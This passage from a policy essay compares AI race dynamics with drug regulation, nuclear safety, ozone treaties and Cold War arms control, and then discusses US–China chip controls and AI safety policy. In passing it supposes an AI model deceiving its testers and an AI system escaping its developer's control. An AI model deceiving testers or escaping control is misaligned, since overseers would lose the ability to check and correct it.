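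Thalidomide is an unusually clear comparison because it did far more harm where regulators let companies sell it. It is only one drug, though, and regulators can also do harm by delaying good medicines. Critics complained for years that the FDA was too slow. In 1992, Congress made drug companies pay fees so the agency could hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. By 2002, it aimed to finish reviewing new drugs within ten months.

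Drug companies can afford long trials because regulators can bar sales of untested drugs. A company that spends years on tests therefore doesn't lose the market to a rival that skips them. Patents and periods of exclusive sale then help the company recover what it spent. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the regulator leaves a company with little advantage from cutting corners and little exposure when it is careful.

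The American rules also applied to a German drug without Germany's agreement. That appeals to a government that wants to regulate foreign AI, but it worked because a pill mostly harms people where companies sell it. An AI system that escaped its developer's control, or that helped someone attack a foreign power grid, could harm people even in a country that had banned it.

### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led American electricity companies to set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), by the end of that year. According to notes of a 1979 meeting at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, INPO's organisers planned to hire about 200 people but still had to convince the companies' chief executives that it would be useful. The notes list regional meetings for this purpose (NRC,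 1979).

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is based on the idea that an accident at one plant can ruin the whole industry. It collects operating data from every member, visits plants and spreads good practice among them. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as calling INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Membership is voluntary, but every American electricity company with a nuclear plant belongs.

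Nuclear plant operators joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) partly for financial reasons. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that federal law had made operators insure one another, so each had a direct interest in how well the others ran their plants. Insurers also use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

Askell and colleagues also contrast INPO with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the American chemical industry that is generally considered less successful. They suggest that INPO may work better partly because it has an agreement with a government agency that can monitor it and impose real penalties. Self-regulation may therefore depend on the backing of a government regulator.

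The United States has had no nuclear accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. This alone is weak evidence because serious accidents are so rare, and government oversight also became stricter after the accident. That oversight had its own weaknesses. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a critical report by a watchdog group, found that the regulator had left some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years.

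INPO's work also appears to have paid for itself. MIT researchers modelled its effects in 1998 and found fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Competition gives companies little reason to drop precautions that pay for themselves.

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led nuclear operators to extend this system across the Cold War divide. Operators from East and West met in Moscow on 15 May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell, and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its first international team of inspectors visited a plant in Hungary in 1992, and its members now run more than 460 reactors, according to WANO. WANO didn't prevent the Fukushima accident in 2011, and afterwards it set up a commission to strengthen its own work.

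Nuclear operators could show each other their mistakes without losing business, because a power plant in Hungary doesn't compete for customers with one in Pennsylvania. An AI developer that let a competitor inspect its work might give away the methods that keep it ahead.

The recent push to build new reactors tests whether the arrangement can survive a race. The American government wanted new kinds of reactor running by July 2026, and nine companies joined its pilot programme. In April, only one belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others were considering it, and one said it was too early to commit before the government had settled its own rules. A former official told Camacho that newcomers tend to see INPO as more red tape because they haven't yet experienced its benefits. It may matter that the industry's most admired voluntary safety system has had trouble recruiting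 companies in a hurry.

### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, spent years disputing the need for strict limits. It endorsed an international agreement in 1986, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

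The scientific evidence had grown stronger by then, particularly after researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its position. American manufacturers feared that the United States would restrict CFCs on its own and leave foreign competitors free to sell them. The substitutes they were developing cost more, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. A treaty, once it looked possible, offered these companies a way to switch together.

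The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It also required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. A country that hoped to profit by staying out would lose customers and suppliers in member countries. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

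Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without negotiating a new treaty, and a two-thirds majority can bind everyone if they can't reach consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that countries must ratify. The members tightened the limits quickly. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

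Countries have since phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol covers. In their 2022 assessment, United Nations scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. But in 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. This kind of cheating was hard to hide because anyone with the right instruments can detect CFCs in the air.

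Ozone is the only one of the four cases in which governments acted without waiting for a deadly disaster. But they had a visible warning in the Antarctic ozone hole, and the industry had substitutes it could sell. A safer substitute for a frontier model would need to do the same work at an acceptable price, and a developer that expects the next model to be far more valuable than the current one is unlikely to consider the current one a substitute.

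### What can work between rivals

Rivals can share lessons from accidents and inspect each other without any authority above them, as aviation and nuclear power show. These arrangements last when members give up little by taking part and one member's failure hurts everyone. They are weaker when the information is commercially or militarily valuable. Inspectors from another country also usually have no power to shut anything down. For example, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) can advise a plant but must leave closing it to a national regulator.

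Each country can also control access to its own market without its rivals' consent, which gives foreign companies that want to sell there a reason to meet its standards. A group of countries can also agree to restrict trade with anyone who stays outside, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did. This is close to the penalty in the stag hunt, which made being careful the better choice whatever the rival did. But the penalty only works if losing trade would hurt the country. A government doesn't need foreign customers if it builds AI for its own army and intelligence services, and it doesn't need foreign suppliers if it can make its own chips.

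Other supports for safety do need a common authority. Only a court that both sides obey can reliably make a company in one country pay for harm in the other, and only a regulator with power over both companies can make both finish their tests before launching. The United States and China could each pass the same law and enforce it on their own companies, but each would depend on the other to keep enforcing it, even when a lead in AI seemed within reach. Governments had little to gain from unsafe airlines or medicines, but some expected to gain from rushing carelessly when they were developing nuclear weapons.

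## How did rival states limit dangerous technologies before AI?

Nuclear and biological weapons pose the strongest challenge to the claim that states will find it unusually hard to coordinate on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union developed both as enemies, in secret, believing that falling behind could lose them a war. They still agreed on limits within about three decades. They mostly kept to the nuclear limits, but the Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons on a huge scale.

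### The plan to prevent a nuclear race

When the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, no other country had atomic weapons. In January 1946, the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, how the world might control atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the plan the committee produced in March with help from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

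The committee thought that inspections alone would fail. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control all uranium and run every activity with a military use. Countries could keep their own power stations, using fuel from the authority. The authority would spread its own plants among many countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no side would be far ahead. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, compliance would rest on openness and cooperation, with no immediate punishment for violators. The committee also made a serious technical mistake in believing that the authority could treat the fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it.

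Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted to stop the Soviet Union from vetoing such punishment in the Security Council. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end and could keep making them for most of the process.

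Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every country with atomic weapons, at that point only the United States, would destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

Each side wanted the other to take the step that would be hardest to reverse. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union could bargain only with American ignorance of its scientific progress and its uranium. The first step of the Baruch Plan would have revealed both, after which the United States could have abandoned the plan and lost little.

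Ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the commission lasted until 1952.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the negotiations would have failed even with better diplomacy. Inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet programme. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and did not seem to fear an arms race. Many American officials weren't very worried either, because they expected to stay ahead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. One American war plan assumed the American nuclear monopoly would probably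 last until 1956.

The study relies mostly on American records, and it covers one episode that a different leader or crisis might have changed. Still, the episode is consistent with the formal models, in which governments act on the danger they perceive. Two cities had just been destroyed, but leaders on both sides thought they could manage a race.

### The missile gap

Some of the racing that followed was a response to weapons that didn't exist. In 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in missiles.

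The once-secret estimates look like this beside the numbers that the Soviet Union had, or that American analysts later thought it had:

| Date of American estimate | Soviet ICBM force forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 missiles possible in 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| Early 1960 | 36 missiles by the end of 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 launchers by mid-1963 | 105–120 launchers in October 1963 |

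The 1958 figure comes from the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which also lists 500 missiles as possible by 1961 or 1962. According to a footnote, the analysts picked these numbers arbitrarily to measure what Soviet industry could manage, not to predict what the Soviet Union would build. Politicians often treated such figures as predictions.

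The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes who gained from the mistaken belief in a missile gap. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates. In late 1957 it expected 500 Soviet missiles by 1960. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap in his presidential campaign. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the real number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

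By September 1961, American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union for about a year. In the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief still thought there were about 50. Even the new estimate was too high if the Soviet Union had only four missiles, the number Emery-Xu and colleagues give. But the agencies' forecast for 1963 was close to the 105 to 120 launchers analysts estimated that October, according to the Office of the Historian.

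The United States had at least as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union throughout the supposed missile gap. It eventually deployed 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines, according to the National Security Archive (2006). It had other reasons to want missiles, so nobody can say how many it would have built without the scare. Khrushchev meant his bluff to make the Soviet Union safer, but it gave the Americans an argument for building more missiles, which the Soviet Union then spent years trying to match.

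### Safety inside the nuclear programmes

The Soviet Union made the plutonium for its first bomb at Mayak, a secret complex in the Ural Mountains. In early 1949, operators had to shut down the complex's first reactor because of damaged tubes. The country had too little uranium to throw the radioactive fuel away, so workers took it out, sorted it and used it again. Many of them received very large doses of radiation. The Soviet Union tested its bomb that August.

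Mayak also released liquid radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river with tens of thousands of people living downstream. Many villagers drank the water, and the authorities didn't tell them why it was dangerous. In September 1957, a tank of waste exploded after its cooling system failed. The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people over the next two years but didn't publicly acknowledge the accident until 1989.

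In the reactor accident, managers accepted a specific danger to save time. The race explains less of what came later. The Soviet Union already had the bomb when most of the waste entered the river, and had had it for eight years when the tank exploded. Secrecy and the lack of any independent regulator or free press also let managers neglect safety, though the race was one reason for the secrecy. Neither superpower would show its plutonium plants to the other, so their engineers couldn't learn from each other's accidents the way airlines did.

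Rival states did share some safety methods. By the early 1960s, the United States had placed nuclear weapons at bases across Europe, some of which belonged to its allies. American engineers developed coded locks, later called permissive action links, to prevent the weapons' unauthorised use. Military commanders resisted the locks because a weapon that is harder to fire without permission may also be harder to fire quickly, which is a military version of the safety tax. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records Kennedy's decision that June to buy locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands.

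That December, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The United States gained from any device that made an unauthorised Soviet launch less likely, and describing the locks didn't help the Soviet Union to attack. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, though it is hard to know how much the American example influenced this.

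This kind of sharing is easiest when the technology is simple. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses Jeffrey Ding's work on American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. More complex technologies required much more trust, because engineers had to work together closely and each side risked exposing sensitive information. By the same logic, AI developers could share a test for dangerous behaviour more easily than a training method.

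### The Cuban crisis and the first agreements

Soviet and American leaders had tried to cooperate before they came close to war. In July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviets rejected the proposal two weeks later. In March 1958, the Soviet government offered to stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did too. All three countries stopped that autumn, after rushing through many last tests, and began negotiating a permanent ban.

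*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study of early nuclear cooperation, explains that the pause in nuclear testing ended because negotiators couldn't agree on how to detect cheating, officials at home pressed for new tests, and each government was tempted to seek a public relations advantage. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. For thirteen days, the two governments were close to war. Messages between them were slow. One letter from Khrushchev took many hours to reach Kennedy in full, and Khrushchev had his final offer broadcast on the radio to save time. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles after the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

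The first result was a hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States proposed it in December 1962, and the two governments signed an agreement in June 1963. The hotline carried written messages by teleprinter because leaders might misunderstand each other on the telephone. Neither side had to give up weapons or trust the other's promises.

The test ban took longer because underground explosions can resemble earthquakes. The United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites inside the Soviet Union. In early 1963, it asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The two governments and Britain then left underground tests out of the treaty and agreed to ban nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks, and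 they signed the treaty on 5 August 1963.

The test ban protected people from radioactive fallout, so it is an example of rivals coordinating on safety during an arms race. It did much less to slow that race. Both superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

### Limits on the spread and number of weapons

Britain, France and China had all tested atomic bombs by the end of 1964. Both superpowers wanted to stop more countries from getting them, but American plans for a shared NATO nuclear force made agreement difficult because Soviet leaders feared the force would bring West Germany closer to having a bomb. According to McDonnell, the superpowers settled this between themselves from 1964 to 1966. The United States could keep its existing arrangements in Europe, and West Germany would not get nuclear weapons of its own.

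This allowed the wider negotiations to succeed. The United States had presented a draft treaty in August 1965, and countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

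Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, including four outside the treaty. The treaty is only part of the explanation, because American and Soviet security guarantees also gave many countries less reason to want a bomb. Its unequal terms still draw complaints. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that critics raise the same objection to proposals for a "club" of advanced countries to govern AI.

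The United States and the Soviet Union were slower to limit their own arsenals. They had planned to begin missile talks in 1968, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969. In May 1972, they signed two agreements. One froze missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 for American ICBMs and about 1,600 for Soviet ones, with separate limits for submarines. The other limited each country to two missile defence sites. Without this second agreement, each side might have responded to the other's defences by building enough missiles to overwhelm them.

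The two governments checked the limits mainly with satellites, and neither agreement allowed inspectors on the ground. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its missiles from them. The Soviet Union had therefore accepted surveillance much like the kind it refused in 1955. By the time of the agreements, both sides had been photographing each other from space for about a decade, and neither could easily stop the other.

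The limits applied to launchers because satellites could count them. Satellites couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreements left warheads out. Both superpowers then put several warheads on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing. The campaign group ControlAI argues in *Cold War to Code War* that the talks still helped make later reductions possible. In 1987, the two countries agreed for the first time to eliminate an entire class of nuclear missiles.

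### A ban without inspections

In the spring of 1972, the superpowers also signed a far more ambitious agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. It opened for signature on 10 April and banned countries from developing, making or storing biological weapons. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on these weapons in the summer of 1968. In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme, partly because his advisers thought that germs were unreliable weapons and that a country with nuclear arms didn't need them.

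The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators knew that equipment for growing dangerous microbes also has ordinary uses, such as making vaccines, and that a country could easily hide a small programme. Western governments accepted this weakness largely because they expected to lose little by giving up weapons they considered useless.

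The Soviet Union expanded its secret programme soon after signing. In the early 1970s, it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some later said they had believed the United States was cheating as well.

In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. The Soviet biological weapons programme had continued for two decades under a treaty that banned it, and foreign governments learned its true scale only when senior scientists defected.

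Inspectors might not have uncovered everything, but they would have had the right to visit Sverdlovsk. The United States could also accept the risk of keeping to the ban while its rival cheated, because its nuclear weapons would still deter a biological attack. A country that gave up a technology it considered decisive would lack that protection if its rival cheated.

### What made agreement possible

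McDonnell concludes that rivals are more likely to cooperate on nuclear risks when neither expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders think years ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide. He bases this on three early Cold War cases, chosen to include both successes and failures. Three cases can't establish a rule, but the wider record helps show when each condition matters.

| Subject | Talks began | Talks ended | Nuclear balance | Means of checking |
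|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | June 1946 | No agreement by 1949 | American monopoly for most of the period | International ownership and inspections |
| Test ban | October 1958 | August 1963 | United States far ahead | Detection from a distance |
| Hotline | December 1962 | June 1963 | United States far ahead | None needed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | Soviet Union catching up | Inspections in countries without the bomb |
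| Missile limits | November 1969 | May 1972 | Rough parity | Mainly satellites |
| Biological weapons | Summer 1968 | April 1972 | Rough parity | None |

A frightening event can make leaders more willing to compromise. The Cuban missile crisis changed how Kennedy and Khrushchev thought about the danger, and they concluded two agreements within ten months. Hiroshima was also frightening, but it made Stalin want a bomb more urgently. Leaders agreed to the missile limits without a comparable crisis. Fear seems to help most when leaders on both sides think the race itself is dangerous and that getting ahead won't protect them.

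Rough parity mattered most when the superpowers limited their main weapons. The Soviet Union would not freeze its missile forces while it was far behind, and the United States had less reason to bargain while it was far ahead. The two countries did not need parity to set up the hotline, which favoured neither side. They also agreed on a test ban in 1963, when the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, since both could keep testing underground.

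Negotiators also made more progress when they chose limits they could check. They left underground nuclear tests out of the 1963 test ban because those tests were hard to verify, and they later limited missile launchers because each side could count the other's. The Biological Weapons Convention was a complete ban with no means of verification, and it failed to stop the Soviet Union from running the world's largest biological weapons program.

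None of the nuclear agreements required a superpower to give up its ability to destroy the other, whereas the Baruch Plan eventually would have. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons become less useful once a country can survive an attack and strike back, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. A hotline for AI emergencies would be modest by Cold War standards, but a ban on superintelligence, like the Baruch Plan, would require rivals to give up something they think could decide their future.

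### Did they agree too late?

This history offers limited comfort because the agreements came after years of almost unrestrained racing. Baruch gave his speech 17 years before the test ban and almost 26 years before the first limits on missiles. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, there were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. By 1972, the superpowers had about 40,000 between them.

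They also had narrow escapes. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which completed most of the steps needed to explode. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

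Historians can only study a nuclear race that people survived. The record would look much the same whether the risk of nuclear war was high and the world was lucky, or the risk was low and leaders managed it well. The agreements show that bitter rivals can eventually limit a dangerous technology, but not that it is safe to wait for them to do so.

Governments could move faster now because they already know how hotlines work and have decades of experience designing limits that each side can check. But that experience is of little use if agreement also depends on conditions that only a race creates, such as parity. The superpowers reached parity because the Soviet Union built thousands of weapons to catch up.

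If the United States and China are already close in AI, they might be evenly matched enough to strike a bargain without a long race first. But in some of the formal models, rivals take less care when they are close, so parity may make the period before an agreement more dangerous even if it makes the agreement easier to reach.

The superpowers also had the advantage that their governments owned the bombs and paid for the research, so two leaders could negotiate over everything that mattered in their countries' nuclear programmes. By contrast, Zaidi and Dafoe expect private companies to keep advancing AI whatever governments do.

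## What does rivalry between states add to competition between companies?

Companies in the same country can push one another into cutting back on safety even without a foreign rival. The race models work the same way whether the players are two firms or two superpowers. Rivalry between states matters if it adds to the pressure or removes the usual ways of relieving it. It could do so for four reasons: nobody can enforce a rule on both states, each may refuse a deal that helps the other more, both keep secrets, and each may feel threatened when the other protects itself.

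### Nobody to enforce the rules

Suppose an American AI company suspects a competitor of *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If the competitor is in California, the company can sue, and a court can make the competitor hand over records and pay damages. If the competitor is in Hangzhou, an American court can still rule against it but can't seize its records or money in China. The company can only block suspicious accounts or ask its own government to retaliate. An American rule against releasing untested models would be hard to enforce in China for the same reason.

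Rivalry between states can discourage governments from using their authority over companies at home, which makes the lack of a common authority over states matter less. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years, though the measure never became law. Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the measure's supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without it.

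### Deals that help the rival more

Two companies might happily sign a deal that earns one of them $2 billion and the other $5 billion. A state might refuse a similar deal if it fears that its rival will use the larger gain against it. Political scientists call this a concern for *relative gains*. Joseph Grieco, who studied why states turn down useful agreements, wrote the value of a deal to a state as

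*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is what the state gains, *W* is what its rival gains, and *k* is how much the state minds the difference.

Suppose the United States and China consider sharing their best methods for finding dangerous behaviour in AI models, and that the deal is worth 2 to the United States and 5 to China because China's testers have more to learn. If the United States subtracts *k* times the gap between the two gains, it values the deal at 2 − 3*k*. It therefore refuses if *k* is above two thirds, even though the deal would make it safer. China would accept at any value of *k*. Negotiators can win American agreement by making the gains more equal. If China offers something in return that changes the gains to 3 and 4, the United States accepts unless *k* is above 3.

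*k* resembles enmity in the race models, but it applies to every bargain during the race as well as to who wins. It also varies with what the states are bargaining over. A state has little reason to mind a rival's gain if the rival can't turn it into power. A test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon adds little to a country's strength, and it makes a disaster that could reach both countries less likely. States would be more reluctant to share a method that makes models both safer and more useful. For example, researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted.

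### Secrets about dangers and precautions

Companies keep secrets to protect their products. States add spies, classified research and laws against disclosure. If a Chinese laboratory discovers that its new model deceives its testers, an American laboratory about to train a similar one may never hear about it. If the Chinese laboratory then pauses training for two months, the Americans may not hear about that either, and would have to plan as if their rival were still training at full speed.

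China and the United States are each more secretive about some things than others. Abiri points out that scholars have to infer what Beijing intends from public statements and successive drafts of rules, while American policymakers hold open hearings. But Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of many of their best models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private. Foreigners can use the weights to test what a model can do, but they can't tell from them how carefully its developer tested it or whether the developer has a better one that it hasn't released.

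### Chip controls and the security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when states can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A country that buys AI chips might use them to find and repair flaws in its own software or to attack someone else's, whereas fortifying a border doesn't threaten anyone's capital.

On 7 October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The department wanted to stop China from using American technology to modernise its military, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Because the same chips can serve a hospital or an army, the controls also covered civilian buyers. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan,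 had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the Americans meant the controls to hold back China's whole economy, and Beijing describes them in much the same way. In July 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing the development of others, as Abiri recounts. China's leaders have also put a great deal of money behind this grievance, so it is probably more than diplomatic exaggeration.

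Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded to the 2022 controls by making weaker versions of its chips for China. In October 2023, the Commerce Department changed its technical limits to cover more chips and extended the licensing rules to more than 40 countries to stop Chinese buyers from going through third parties.

U.S. export controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, but they don't explain everything that followed, because China's government had wanted to make its own advanced chips long before. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a processor more advanced than the controls were supposed to let Chinese factories make. In May 2024, the government set up a 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) fund for the chip industry. Huawei also expanded its Ascend line of AI chips and linked hundreds of them together to make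 up for each chip's weakness. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping urged senior officials to master high-end chips and the software that runs on them.

In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using China's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. An American restriction meant to keep China behind had encouraged it to build a substitute, and that substitute led to another American measure.

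The two governments can also suspend their restrictions. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its trade restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on its blacklists. Ten days later, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that factories around the world need. After trade talks, each government suspended its measure for a year. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) describes the American suspension. The Trump administration also blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, in April 2025, allowed it again that summer, and said in December that it would allow the more powerful H200. The US government evidently thinks it can trade away some of these controls, which makes it harder to believe that each one is vital to national security.

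### Closing the cloud

Chinese companies weren't allowed to buy certain chips, but they could still rent them from data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule meant to prevent this, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries under American arms embargoes, more than a set limit of computing power. The limit equals the full capacity of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is little more than a third of the 2,048 chips of similar processing power that DeepSeek reported using to train the model it released in December 2024.

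Data centres that bought their chips before the rule may also need a licence if they start renting them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those already renting out more than the limit have 90 days to get one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule covers anyone who uses rented chips to train a model for a restricted company. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. It also adds licence requirements for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

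Some American officials seem not to have wanted the rule. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over the practice. According to the department's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites this as evidence of a split within the government.

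Officials in Washington can see the rule as closing a gap in existing controls, while in Beijing it may look like the United States interfering in a Malaysian data centre to stop a Chinese company from training a customer service chatbot. Both descriptions are accurate, and the rule gives that company another reason to use Huawei's chips.

Chip controls may still make the race safer. In the simplest race model, the leader can choose a safety level of *D*/*e*, its lead divided by its rival's enmity. The controls could increase *D* by slowing China down, but they could also increase *e* by convincing China that an American victory would be a disaster for it. Nobody has measured either effect, but if *D* and *e* both doubled, the leader could be no more careful than before.

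This may not be a security dilemma. If China's leaders would seek dominance in AI whatever the United States did, easing the controls would only help them achieve it sooner. China's aims can't be inferred from the dispute over chips, because a government would want chip factories whether it was frightened or ambitious.

### Governments that loosen rules to win

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI when he took office in January 2025. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Abiri recounts that the new administration called the order's requirements "onerous" and said they threatened American technological leadership.

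The administration published its full strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, that July. The plan says that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI and has to win, as it won the space race. It tells agencies to find and remove rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI laws when they hand out federal money for AI, so that the money doesn't go to states with burdensome ones. This is good evidence that rivalry can weaken rules, because the government itself gave the race as its reason.

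The plan also calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. The administration was willing to support precautions against spies and terrorists, and mostly objected to rules that would slow American companies down.

Trump took a similar position when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026. He said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The day before, his government had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, but the channel didn't require American companies to slow down.

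Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, though he admits the evidence is more circumstantial. In July 2023, regulators issued rules for chatbots and similar services that were looser than their draft. They dropped a requirement for every service to get a licence in advance and an unrealistic demand for accuracy. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over foreign ones. But China kept its security assessments and strict controls on content, so a Chinese chatbot still faced more official scrutiny before launch than an American one. Beijing may be willing to accept delays when it thinks its political control is at stake.

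### Promises that depend on competitors

Some AI companies have written competition into their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the safeguards it will use for dangerous models. OpenAI may relax its requirements if "another frontier AI developer" releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause does not distinguish between developers by nationality, so such a release by Google would count as much as one by DeepSeek.

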